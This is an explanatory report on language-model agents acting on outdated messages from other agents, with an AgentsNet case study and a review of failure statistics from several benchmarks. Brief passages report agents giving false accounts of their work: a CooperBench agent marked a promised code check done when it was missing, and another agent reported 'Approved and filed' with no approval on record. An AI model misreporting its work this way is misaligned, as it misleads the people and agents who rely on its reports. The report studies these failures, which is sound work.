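# Outdated messages in conversations between language-model agents

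## When does a message between agents become outdated?

A message between language-model agents is outdated if it was accurate when the sender wrote it but is no longer accurate when the receiver acts on it. For example, a scheduling assistant might read that a colleague is free on Thursday, then book a room for that day after the colleague's schedule has filled up. People make the same mistake, but agents face particular risks because of how software feeds messages to language models and because developers now run many agents side by side, sometimes with text messages as the only link between them.

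### Agents and their contexts

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The harness also delivers messages, runs tools and enforces rules. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt, and the model responds with either a final reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model gives a final reply. The text that the model receives at each step is its context. Codex sends the whole history with every request, so the only information the model has from earlier steps is what the harness includes in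 the context.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets one working session write to another. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, the receiving model gets the sender's name, usually a reply address, and the text, but never the sender's conversation history or files. Anything the sender reads or does after writing reaches the receiver only if the sender writes again. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compare teams of language-model agents to networks of separate computers that cooperate by exchanging messages. Each agent has its own context and a partial view of the whole, and several work at once. The researchers expect this arrangement to cause coordination problems, including agents acting on stale information.

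### Rounds and free-running conversations

Some systems run all their agents in synchronized rounds. In each round, every agent reads the last messages sent to it and writes new ones. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of coordination in networks of agents, uses this scheme. All agents write at the same time and see each other's messages only in the next round, though an agent may choose not to message a neighbor. Every message is therefore one round old when its receiver reads it. Suppose one agent proposes Thursday while the other proposes Friday. In the next round, each reads the other's proposal and switches to that day, so they still disagree.

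Other systems let agents write at any moment, and the delay depends on the harness. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests two coding agents as they add different features to the same software, and a message enters the partner's prompt at the partner's next step. Claude Code delivers messages between tool calls, and starts a new turn if the receiving session is idle. GitHub's Copilot developer kit queues messages by default until the current turn is over, but a "steering" message takes effect within that turn, after any tool call the agent has already committed to (*Steering and queueing*, GitHub documentation). In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), the sender could carry on at once or wait for an answer until a time limit ran out.

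Agents in a free-running conversation also have to decide when to write. *Time to Talk* (2025), a study of group chat in the party game Mafia, used a separate scheduler that received the current time and the time of every earlier message and decided whether to post. Most agents have no such component. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, point out that current models normally read, think, act and then read again, while in many real settings new inputs arrive as the model is thinking. They built a framework in which these activities overlap. Without one, a correction can sit in the receiver's queue while the receiver finishes acting on the original statement.

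### Three times

Suppose two agents are arranging a meeting, one for Ada and one for Ben. At 9:00 Ben's agent tells Ada's agent that Ben is free on Thursday at 15:00, which is true. At 11:00 Ben agrees to see a client in that slot. At 14:00 Ada's agent, which has received no messages since 9:00, books a room for Thursday at 15:00 and invites five people.

An outdated message always involves these three times:

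- At *t*1 the sender writes a message, and the message is accurate.
- At *t*2 the fact changes.
- At *t*3 the receiver acts on the message without having learned of the change.

The receiver has "learned" of a change once text reporting it has entered the receiver's context. If Ben's agent sends a correction at 13:58 and the harness holds it until Ada's agent finishes its turn, the 9:00 message is still outdated at 14:00. It also doesn't matter whether Ben's agent had received news of the change. Ben may have agreed to the client on the phone, so neither agent could have mentioned it.

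A message's age alone doesn't determine whether it is outdated. A month-old message giving the spelling of Ben's surname is still accurate, while a message sent forty seconds ago may already be outdated. If delivery is slow enough, *t*2 can pass before the message is read, so the message is outdated on arrival. An outdated message can also become accurate again. If the client cancels at noon, the morning's message is accurate at 14:00, and Ada's agent books correctly by luck.

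Ada's agent may not have reasoned badly. *Global Coherence* (2026), a theoretical paper on teams of agents, uses the term "observation aliasing" for two situations that look the same to every participant but call for different actions. According to its theorem, a policy can guarantee a valid action from what it observes if and only if some action is valid in every world consistent with that observation. At 14:00, the context of Ada's agent is identical whether or not the client took the slot, but booking the room is right in one case and wrong in the other. If the agent's only choices are to book or not, rereading the conversation more carefully can't help, because the conversation doesn't show whether the client took the slot.

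### Why the old statement stays

An agent's context usually grows without earlier text being removed, even when that text is outdated. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect for agents that work on shared files and servers. Once an agent has read a value, it treats that value as current at every later step until it reads again or the software notifies it of a change. The paper covers shared systems, not dialogue, but the same effect occurs in dialogue because a partner's message is also text in the context.

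Leaving old text unchanged saves computation. A provider can reuse earlier computation only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so editing a sentence near the top means more computation at the next step. Codex therefore records changes by adding new messages. If the working directory changes mid-conversation, Bolin explains, the harness inserts a new message in the same format as the original and leaves the original in place. The context then contains two statements of the current directory, both in the present tense, and only their order shows which is correct.

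Corrections between agents work the same way. If Ben's agent had written at 11:05 that Ben was no longer free on Thursday, the context of Ada's agent would have contained "free on Thursday at three" followed by "not free on Thursday at three". That contradiction is easy to resolve, but it is harder if the later message reads "Ben is seeing the client on Thursday afternoon" and does not mention the meeting.

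The exception is compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter version when a conversation grows too long for the model. In an early form of compaction in Codex, the model summarized the existing conversation. Such a summary can drop an old statement, but it can also repeat one, because the model writes it without checking Ben's calendar again.

### Failures that look similar

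Ada can end up with a useless room in several other ways, and a transcript may not show at a glance which one occurred.

Ben's agent may have been wrong from the start. Perhaps it never opened the calendar, and Ben already had a client on Thursday at three when it wrote "free". The message would then be false rather than outdated. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded a real instance in a contract negotiation, where one agent reported "Approved and filed" although its lead found no approval record in the designated place. False and outdated messages look the same to the receiver. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know how things stood at *t*1, which here means checking Ben's calendar as of 9:00 as well as the chat.

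Forgetting a message is nearly the reverse of relying on an outdated one, which does damage because the receiver retained it and used it. In a case of forgetting, Ben's agent wrote that Thursday was impossible, but Ada's agent booked Thursday anyway because the message had dropped out of its context or was buried in it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists forgetting what was said among the ways communication between agents fails, and adds that models retrieve information imperfectly from large contexts and favor recent material.

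A correction can also arrive in time and be ignored, as when Ada's agent reads at 11:05 that the slot is gone and books it at 14:00 anyway. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates "selection", whether agents identify and send the relevant evidence, from "utilization", whether recipients correctly use what they receive. An ignored correction is a failure of utilization. It differs from an outdated message, where the receiver had no news to use. Failures of utilization are easy to find. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42 percent to cases in which one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.

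The last of these failures is the unkept commitment. A commitment is an agent's statement of what it will do, which a partner may rely on. Ben's agent writes "I will hold Thursday at three for you" and never enters it in the calendar. In one CooperBench run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of a file and later reported the job done, with a checkmark, but the code was missing after the merge. Later events didn't make either message outdated; the agent didn't keep its promise, and its report was false when sent.

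A broken promise can be hard to distinguish from an outdated message. If Ben's agent did plan at 9:00 to hold the slot but dropped the plan at 11:00 without saying so, its morning message accurately reported its plan and later became outdated. If it kept the plan but failed to act on it, it broke a promise. An observer with only the transcript may be unable to tell which happened. Published classifications often do not try to make these distinctions. Shekkizhar and colleagues, for example, have one category for agents that act on a "wrong or stale picture" of what the other side holds, which covers both false and outdated beliefs. Their narrower category, "temporal-validity failure", is closer to describing outdated messages because it includes agents that act on an approval after it has lapsed.

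### Reports of fact and reports of intention

Some statements go out of date much more easily than others. In a task where agents must form pairs, one agent might write "I am paired" and another "I plan to pair with Chloe". The first message states a fact, which stays accurate unless the pair breaks up. The second states an intention, which goes out of date if Chloe declines, Chloe pairs with somebody else, or the sender gets a better offer.

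An agent's message that it plans to pair with Chloe also becomes outdated if the plan succeeds, because the agent has then already paired with her. A reader who took the message to mean "not available" is still right if the plan succeeded, but wrong if it failed. Announced plans can change quickly. In a task where neighbors had to join different groups, Grötschla and colleagues observed three agents tell others which group they would join and then choose a different one after hearing of their neighbors' choices.

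Ordinary wording can make it unclear whether an agent has done something or only intends to. "I'm taking Thursday" can mean that the booking exists or that the speaker is about to attempt it. A receiver that mistakes the intention for an existing booking will rely on the message for too long.

Facts also differ in how long they stay true, even within one message. Anthropic's documentation gives a sample message from one session to another: "The new column is tenant_id, and rebasing on main is safe now." Rebasing on main means moving one's own changes onto the latest shared version of the code. The column name will probably stay the same until somebody deliberately changes it, but rebasing is safe only until the next troublesome change to the shared code, which might be ten minutes away. Whether a statement reports a fact or an intention is therefore only a rough guide to how long it will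 stay true. A better guide is how many ordinary events could make it false.

### Divided work, bookings and common files

The harm an outdated message does depends on how much agents rely on one another. Mieczkowski and colleagues built coding tasks of twenty parts each, with eighteen independent parts in one version and sixteen interdependent parts in another. An outdated message about the design of part four would do little harm in the first version, since hardly any agent needs that part, but in the second, several agents might build on it. Outdated information can also delay work. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that agents sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which keeps the tasks that depend on it blocked.

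Outdated messages matter more when agents make bookings, because a room, a time slot or a sum of money can usually go to only one party, and because the action may be hard to undo. Ada's agent, for example, has already invited five people.

When agents share files, the damage can stay hidden longer. Anthropic's guide states that two agents editing the same file will overwrite each other's work. Giving each agent a separate copy prevents this, but each then depends on messages to know what the other's copy contains. One failure pattern Khatua and colleagues list is an agent writing code against an "outdated contract", an earlier version of how two pieces of code are supposed to fit together. For example, one agent might report that a function takes two inputs and later add a third, while its partner keeps writing calls with two. The two sets of changes may touch different lines and merge without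 conflict, and the program fails only when somebody runs it.

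## What does a documented failure look like?

The clearest published example of agents acting on outdated messages comes from AgentsNet, a benchmark by Grötschla and colleagues that runs its agents in synchronized rounds. An appendix to their July 2025 paper describes it under the title "Things Change". The task required two agents, Kyle and Dorothy, to pair up, and both were free to do so. Each answered that it had no available partner, because it relied on a refusal the other had sent early in the conversation.

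### The pairing task

AgentsNet arranges agents in a network where each agent can write only to its neighbors, the agents it is directly connected to. Each agent's instructions give its own name, its neighbors' names, the total number of agents and the number of rounds, but not the layout of the rest of the network. In every round, an agent reasons step by step and then writes a separate message to each neighbor it wants to contact. The neighbors receive the messages but not the reasoning. After the last round, every agent receives the same question and answers it from its own conversation history, without being able to look up what the others have decided.

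In matching, one of the benchmark's five tasks, the agents have to form pairs of neighbors. The goal is a "maximal matching", in which every agent belongs to at most one pair and no two neighbors are both left single. A maximal matching doesn't have to contain as many pairs as possible. Suppose Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan stand in a line and can write only to the agents beside them. If only Bob and Cat pair up, the matching is maximal, because Ann and Dan aren't neighbors and can't pair. If only Ann and Bob pair up, the matching isn't maximal, because Cat and Dan could still pair.

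At the end, each agent names its partner or answers "None". The instructions allow "None" only if all the agent's neighbors already belong to other pairs. Kyle had four neighbors (Timothy, Henry, Dorothy and Richard), so one outdated message about any of them could make Kyle's "None" wrong.

### Kyle and Dorothy, round by round

All eight agents in this run used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model then in preview. The appendix doesn't include their opening messages, but the replies suggest that Kyle and Dorothy had each approached the other at the start. Kyle thanked Dorothy for its interest, and Dorothy mentioned another neighbor who had "also reached out".

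In round 2, Kyle and Dorothy turned each other down. Kyle wrote, "I've just agreed to pair up with Timothy," and Dorothy wrote, "I'm going to pursue a pairing with another neighbor." Each wished the other luck in finding a partner. Since all agents write at the same time, neither had read the other's refusal when it wrote its own. The refusals did no harm yet, because both agents expected to pair with someone else.

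Both expectations were wrong. Kyle didn't end up with Timothy, and Dorothy didn't end up with anyone. Neither wrote to the other again, and it's unclear from the transcript why. When the software sent the final question, both answered "None".

Dorothy's refusal is a clear example of an outdated message. It was accurate at *t*1, in round 2, when Dorothy planned to pair elsewhere. At *t*2 that plan fell through, and at *t*3 Kyle relied on the refusal in its final answer. Kyle's refusal is harder to classify. If "agreed" meant only that Kyle had accepted an offer from Timothy, the message was accurate. But if Kyle was sending that acceptance in the same round, Timothy hadn't read it yet, so there was no pair. A reader who took the message to mean that there was one would have been wrong, and the pair never formed later.

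By the end, at least, Dorothy was treating Kyle's announced pairing as a completed one. Its final reasoning listed Kyle among the neighbors who had "confirmed they were paired with others", but Kyle had only announced an agreement in round 2 and confirmed nothing to Dorothy afterward.

Kyle described Dorothy's message more accurately. In its final reasoning, it wrote that its neighbors had either paired with someone else or "indicated they were pursuing other options". That is a fair description of what Dorothy wrote, but Kyle treated Dorothy's intention as a settled fact. Grötschla and colleagues point out that neither agent considered that its neighbor's situation might have changed just as its own had.

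Dorothy might have been able to work out that Kyle was free, because Dorothy's reasoning shows that it had also heard from Timothy, the partner Kyle had named. If Timothy had said it was pairing with someone else, such as Henry, Dorothy's history contained two contradictory messages. If Timothy had said only that it was paired, the message would have seemed to support Kyle's story. The appendix doesn't print what Timothy wrote, so we can't tell whether a careful rereading would have exposed the problem.

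Timothy might also have been able to help, since it was in contact with both Dorothy and Kyle. If Timothy had told Dorothy that it wasn't pairing with Kyle, Dorothy would have had a good reason to write to Kyle again. Agents in AgentsNet sometimes step in like this. In a different run with the same model, an agent named Kayla noticed that two of its neighbors had both proposed joining Group 4, although they were also neighbors of each other and the task required them to choose different groups. Kayla warned them both without being asked.

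### How much time was left?

Eight-agent networks get five rounds in this task. How many remained after the refusals depends on what the appendix means by "round 2". The agents' instructions describe a round as reading and then writing, repeated for all five rounds. Counted this way, the opening messages belong to round 1, and three rounds remained. In the paper's pseudocode, however, agents send their opening messages before a loop whose counter starts at 1. If "round 2" refers to that counter, the refusals were the third set of messages, and only two rounds remained. The refusals fit three remaining rounds better, since both sound like answers to opening offers.

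The agents may not have been able to use all of that time. Suppose three rounds remained and Timothy turned Kyle down in a direct reply. Timothy would have read and answered Kyle's acceptance in round 3, and Kyle would have read the answer in round 4. Kyle could then have told Dorothy that it was free, and Dorothy could have replied in round 5. Three rounds would have been just enough for both to know that they could pair.

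If only two rounds had remained, the same sequence would have left Kyle with one message. Dorothy would have learned from it that Kyle was free, but Kyle would have had to answer the final question without a reply. The pair could still have formed if Kyle had guessed correctly or if both agents had written "I'm free after all" in the same round. Kyle might also have learned sooner that Timothy was taken, for instance if Timothy had announced another partner in round 2. So the five-round limit made a repair harder but not impossible.

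### What the failure cost

Under AgentsNet's main score, a run counts as solved only if the whole network's answer is correct, so this run scored 0 even if the other six agents paired off correctly.

The paper also reports a soft score, which gives credit for partial success. For matching, the formula is 1 − *I*/*n*, where *n* is the number of agents and *I* is the number of inconsistent answers. An answer is inconsistent if the agent names a neighbor that doesn't name it back, names an agent that isn't its neighbor, or answers "None" when a neighbor also answered "None". Kyle and Dorothy gave one inconsistent answer each. If the other six answers were consistent, the soft score was 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

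The alternatives show why the age of the refusals mattered so much. In all three rows below, we assume that the other six agents answered consistently.

| Kyle's answer | Dorothy's answer | Inconsistent answers | Soft score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Dorothy | None | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Dorothy | Kyle | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both agents were free, so "None" was the worst answer they could give. A guess by one of them would have raised the soft score, and a guess by both would have solved the task. But if Dorothy had paired with somebody else, "None" would have been correct, and naming Dorothy would have added an error. Kyle's best answer therefore depended on whether a message from round 2 was still accurate.

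### When the newest message is wrong

Giving less weight to old messages can also cause agents to fail, as it did in "K4 or Star?", another transcript in the same appendix.

The task was vertex cover, in which agents choose coordinators from among themselves so that every pair of neighbors includes at least one coordinator and every coordinator has at least one neighbor who isn't one. The run had four agents, all using OpenAI's o4-mini, and every agent was a neighbor of every other (a network called K4). After three rounds, Douglas, Danielle and Stephen had worked out the layout and agreed on a valid plan in which everyone except Danielle would be a coordinator.

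In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, told the others that it was the center of a star network and should be the only coordinator. This was false, and it contradicted what Jeremy had just heard from the others. Douglas and Stephen believed it and dropped the plan, even though they had good evidence against it. In a star centered on Jeremy, Douglas would have had one neighbor, but Douglas's instructions listed three.

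Danielle noticed the contradiction and sided with the earlier messages, reasoning that two independent agents agreed on the original layout. Her choice did not change the result. The original plan had her answer "No", and Douglas and Stephen now answered "No" as well, which left Jeremy as the only coordinator. Three of the network's six lines, those between Douglas, Stephen and Danielle, had no coordinator at either end, so the soft score would be 0.5 by the paper's formula for this task.

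Jeremy's message had never been true, so it wasn't outdated, but it rules out always believing the most recent message as a simple fix for Kyle and Dorothy's problem. An agent that followed that rule would have failed along with Douglas and Stephen. The rule wouldn't have helped Kyle either, because the most recent message Kyle had from Dorothy was the refusal. Always believing the first message would have saved the vertex cover but wouldn't have fixed the missing pair.

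Even accurate new messages can mislead when everyone reacts to them at once, as with the two agents that swapped Thursday for Friday. The appendix gives an example from coloring, the group-joining task in which Kayla stepped in. The task has one more group than the largest number of neighbors any agent has, so an agent that chooses after all its neighbors can always find a free one, but no agent gets to choose last. In a run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent named Samuel saw too many neighbors heading for Group 2 and proposed Group 3 instead. In the next round, five of its neighbors were proposing Group 3 too.

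Samuel did notice the delay. It complained to its neighbor Tyler that "message lag is confusing", and Tyler replied that their messages had "definitely crossed". Both then restated what they had proposed and what they now saw the others proposing. Kyle and Dorothy's refusals had also crossed, but those two stopped writing, so neither could learn from a later message that anything had changed. The appendix doesn't report whether Samuel's network eventually found a valid grouping, so the comparison shows that agents can notice a delay but not whether noticing it is enough.

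### How well did agents do at matching?

Kyle and Dorothy's run came from the model with the best matching score in the paper. The table gives each model's average soft score for matching in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents. The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.03.

| Model | Soft matching score, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking version | 0.84 |
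| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.77 |
| o4-mini | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.58 |

An average score of 0.93 can hide many failed runs. One missed pair among eight agents lowers a run's score by only 0.25, so if every imperfect run had eight agents and missed exactly one pair, about 28 percent of runs would have failed. The real mix of sizes and errors was different, so this isn't an estimate of the failure rate, but it shows why the soft score is a poor guide to how many networks got everything right.

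All these models are more than a year old, and there appear to be no published AgentsNet results for a named model released in 2026. Researchers have used the benchmark this year, but to study other questions.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, kept the model fixed and varied the shape of the network, using 4 to 100 agents. In matching with 50 agents, the success rate was 0.80 when the agents formed a hierarchy and 0.24 when every agent could write to every other. However, the hierarchy had 13 rounds and the fully connected network had 3. In three rounds, an agent can make an offer, read a refusal and make a second offer, but the neighbor who receives the second offer has no round left to reply. The paper attributes such differences in success to the network's shape, but some of the gap may come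 from the shorter deadline, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The most recent runs are reported in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built on the AgentsNet code and used networks of 16 agents, but with older models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Their error measure for matching is closely related to Kyle and Dorothy's case, because it counts the lines whose two agents both end up without a partner. The score is the natural logarithm of one plus the square of that count, so a run with one such line scores 0.69 and a run with two scores 1.61. With AgentsNet's usual instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.03, so missed pairs were evidently not rare for that model. The agents had enough time, since an ordinary program following a standard pairing algorithm solved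 every network.

This measure can't show why two neighbors both ended up single. They might have relied on outdated refusals, or each might have named a third agent that didn't name it back. Telling these apart requires reading the transcripts, and Rachmut and colleagues report no such analysis. Grötschla and colleagues read transcripts from four of their models, but they used them to illustrate kinds of behavior and don't report how many runs failed the way Kyle and Dorothy's did.

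## How common is the problem?

No published study has counted how often agents in conversation act on outdated messages. Researchers have labeled thousands of failed runs by cause, but they were studying other failures. The closest label, from CooperBench, accounts for 1.3 percent of the coordination problems found in failed runs, and its published example isn't an outdated message.

### What agents lose by working in pairs

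CooperBench, the benchmark for pairs of coding agents, has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. The two features in a task usually touch the same code. Each agent works on its own copy and may take up to 100 actions. The software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if everything passes. For comparison, Khatua and colleagues also had a single agent build both features. These are the success rates, calculated from their counts:

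| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across the five models, successes fell 46 percent, from 1,039 to 558. Weak coding doesn't explain all of the drop. In the version of the paper presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still failed about half the time on pairs of features that each agent could build by itself. Human pairs working under the same constraints solved nine in ten tasks.

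Messaging did not significantly change the average success rate, which was 17.6 percent without messages and 17.1 percent with them. Agents spent up to 20 percent of their actions on messages, and four of the five models produced significantly fewer merge conflicts with messaging. In one run, two agents avoided a conflict but still failed. They exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about which lines of a function each would edit. One agent reported the wrong default value for a new setting, and neither checked it. The message was not outdated, because the value was already wrong when the agent sent it.

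The gap is smaller in newer results. A May follow-up from CooperBench (2026) used GPT-5.5 and found success rates of 56 percent for one agent and 51 percent for two. These pairs could also fetch each other's code through git, the standard tool for sharing versions of a program, so the improvement may come from the model, the setup or both. In 72 percent of the pairs' failures, no tests ran, mostly because the combined changes couldn't be applied or broke the program as it loaded. An outdated message is only one of many things that could have caused these failures.

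### Agents that work to an old interface

Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 label the failed pairs in the January runs using a list of ten symptoms. Human experts independently labeled 50 of these runs and agreed with GPT-5 on 48. The symptom closest to an outdated message is "parameter flow", the paper's name for writing code against an outdated interface. It has a share of 1.3 percent.

GPT-5 could give a run more than one symptom, but the ten shares add up to about 100 percent, so they appear to be shares of labels rather than runs. GPT-5 was supposed to find a coordination failure only if the conversation contained explicit evidence of one. Khatua and colleagues don't report how many runs the 1.3 percent corresponds to. If each of the roughly 2,700 failed runs had received exactly one label, it would be about 35 runs.

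The example given for parameter flow doesn't fit the definition of an outdated message. One agent reported that it had renamed a function from `edit_file` to `edit_files` and that it now handled several files. The other replied that it would continue "based on the current state I see", meaning the old function in its own copy of the code. After the merge, the program passed a list of files to code that expected a single name, and it crashed. The second agent seems to have received the update and relied on its own files anyway, which makes this a failure of utilization. Some of the other cases behind the 1.3 percent may be outdated messages, but the published figures don't count them separately.

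The share could also be too low. An agent that builds on a plan its partner has dropped might duplicate the partner's work or choose an incompatible design, and GPT-5 could have labeled the run "work overlap" (33.2 percent) or "divergent architecture" (29.7 percent) instead.

Khatua and colleagues also searched the conversations for errors, but this search would have missed most outdated messages. They instructed the judging model not to count a mismatch between the agents' views of the code as an error. The model could label a claim incorrect only if something later in the conversation contradicted it. It would not have labeled Kyle and Dorothy's refusals in AgentsNet incorrect, because neither agent wrote to the other again.

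### Why 42 percent is the wrong number

In their hand review of 50 failed runs, Khatua and colleagues assigned each run one of three causes:

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent clearly said what it was doing, and its partner acted as if that work didn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | Agents didn't share plans or status updates effectively, or left questions unanswered |

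The 42 percent covers expectation failures, in which an agent fails to use information about its partner's work, so it is not a rate of outdated messages. Both problems leave an agent with a wrong picture of that work, but more accurate reports might not prevent expectation failures.

Some outdated messages may have been counted in the other two groups. If an agent drops a plan without telling its partner, a reader might label that a broken commitment or a missing status update, and the paper doesn't count such cases separately. The sample is also small. Forty-two percent of 50 runs is 21, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 29 to 56 percent. All 50 runs had failed, so the figure doesn't measure how often the same thing happens in successful runs.

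The researchers also tried to improve coordination by changing the agents' instructions. They started with a basic prompt and added a section for each failure they noticed. In the final version, they told agents that the software would merge both agents' work, asked for exact line numbers, banned placeholder comments in the code and required a status message before an agent finished. According to the paper, agents began coordinating earlier and made fewer overlapping edits, but the overall improvement was marginal. The appendix on these changes doesn't report success rates from before and after, so the size of the effect is unknown.

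None of the added instructions tells an agent to check whether an earlier message is still accurate. The required status message comes closest, but the sender writes it at the end of its work, when the partner may already have relied on the old information. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a prompt could prevent outdated messages in particular.

### Benchmarks where the facts stay fixed

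Messages in a benchmark can become outdated only if something changes after an agent has described it. In two of the largest studies of failures between agents, the task never changes.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for each problem among 2 to 100 agents. For example, each agent might hold a few numbers, and all must report the largest number in the whole set. The study included 1,620 experiments on 30 such problems with three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B). Depending on the experiment, agents wrote to individuals, wrote to everyone or shared files. Simple rules flagged possible failures, and two people then reviewed a selection of runs. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.87, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

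The most common failure, at 37.2 percent, was "premature submission", in which an agent answered before it had been in contact with as many others as the problem required. In one run with 100 agents, an agent answered 208 instead of 114 after contacting only 28 of them. In "consensus failure", at 29.9 percent, the agents submitted more than one answer. One group of 100 submitted 12.

An agent that answers too early is missing information, whereas an agent with an outdated message has information that used to be right. In both cases, the agent should have sent another message before answering. The numbers each agent holds never change during a Silo-Bench run, so a report of those numbers can't become outdated, but a report of an interim result can. For example, an agent might write that the largest number so far is 80, then learn of a 95, while a partner submits 80. Liu and colleagues have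 no label for this, and such a run could fall under either heading.

The percentages are also a poor guide to how often these failures happen in general, because the labeled runs were evidently not a typical sample. The counts imply about 301 labeled runs, of which 153 succeeded. That is about half, while even the best model averaged a success rate of only 36.9 percent across the whole benchmark.

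The other study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), covers debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The study included 7,300 debates on medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects, mostly with three, five or seven agents and at most five rounds. Its analysis covers the 3,211 that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. The agents used open-weight models from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Smaller OpenAI models did most of the labeling, and the labels matched human labels well on a sample of 200 debates.

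The study has six broad categories of failure:

- reasoning and understanding of the task
- communication and deliberation
- consensus and decision
- recovery and correction
- coordination and orchestration
- use of tools and evidence

Recovery and correction problems appeared in 94.9 percent of the failed debates, and consensus problems in 83.4 percent. None of the narrower labels the paper discusses is about expired information. The nearest is "persistent wrong framing after correction", which appeared in 62.1 percent. In these debates, the group kept a mistaken approach even though a correction was available, which is closer to ignoring a correction than to relying on an outdated message.

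Debates can produce outdated messages in a limited way, because two agents can swap answers as the agents in the earlier example swapped Thursday for Friday. The study's label "oscillating consensus" might include some of these swaps. That label appeared in 28.7 percent of failed debates and 14.4 percent of successful ones in a comparison on six of the datasets, but it doesn't distinguish swaps from cases where an answer goes back and forth because an agent is unsure. Pitre and colleagues also note that their debates don't fully cover long tasks in which agents must track a changing state.

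### A category that is too broad

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of systems, with over 200 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks, most of them built for programming or for general office and web tasks. Six experts helped label the transcripts and developed a list of 14 failure modes called MAST. OpenAI's o1 model then applied the list to more transcripts, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77 on the same kappa scale.

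MAST groups six of its failure modes under "inter-agent misalignment", which has a share of 36.94 percent. This is a share of all the failures found, not of all runs, since the shares of MAST's three groups add up to 100 percent. The largest mode in the group, at 13.98 percent, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can occur even if the agent has received no message.

Two of the other modes are closer to the subject. "Fail to ask for clarification" (11.65 percent) could describe a receiver that never checks an old message, but it also covers an agent that guesses at an unclear instruction. "Information withholding" (1.66 percent) could describe a sender that doesn't report a change, but it also covers withholding other information. Neither mode would cover a case where Ben gives a client the slot by phone, his agent doesn't hear of it, and Ada's agent books the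 same slot with no reason to think the old message is unclear.

Later papers sometimes make the group sound closer to outdated messages than it is. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from documented failures, defines misalignment between agents as failing to "correctly track, interpret, or respond to" other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. An agent that relies on an outdated message has lost track of its partner, but the MAST percentage does not measure how often this happens. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a different figure for the same group, 32.3 percent. This probably isn't a second measurement, because several of the paper's other percentages match those in a revised version of MAST.

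### Is there a rate for dialogue?

None of these four studies yields one. Their closest categories measure different things, and their percentages have different bases:

| Study | Closest category | Share | Share of what? | Main difference from an outdated message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | Parameter flow | 1.3% | Coordination problems in failed runs | In the published example, the partner had reported the change |
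| Liu and colleagues | Premature submission | 37.2% | About 301 runs, half of them successful | The information never arrived |
| Cemri and colleagues | Information withholding | 1.66% | All failures found | The withheld information may not concern a change |
| Pitre and colleagues | Persistent wrong framing after correction | 62.1% | 3,211 failed debates | A correction was available |

Outdated messages may be more common in other settings than the two small figures suggest. Agents in these studies mostly worked on tasks with fixed requirements, whereas calendars, prices and stock levels change because of people outside the conversation. We don't know whether a booking system would produce outdated messages far more often than a pair of programming agents, or whether its agents would check for changes so often that few of these messages would do harm.

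Studies of failed runs also miss outdated messages that do no damage. Pitre and colleagues checked 500 successful debates and found at least one error of some kind in 91.2 percent of them. If outdated messages are also common in successful runs, a count limited to failures would be a poor measure of how often agents rely on them.

### How to measure it directly

An experimenter could avoid most of these problems by changing a fact on purpose. The rate of failure can be written as a product of three probabilities:

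P(failure) = P(*C*) × P(*N* | *C*) × P(*A* | *C*, *N*)

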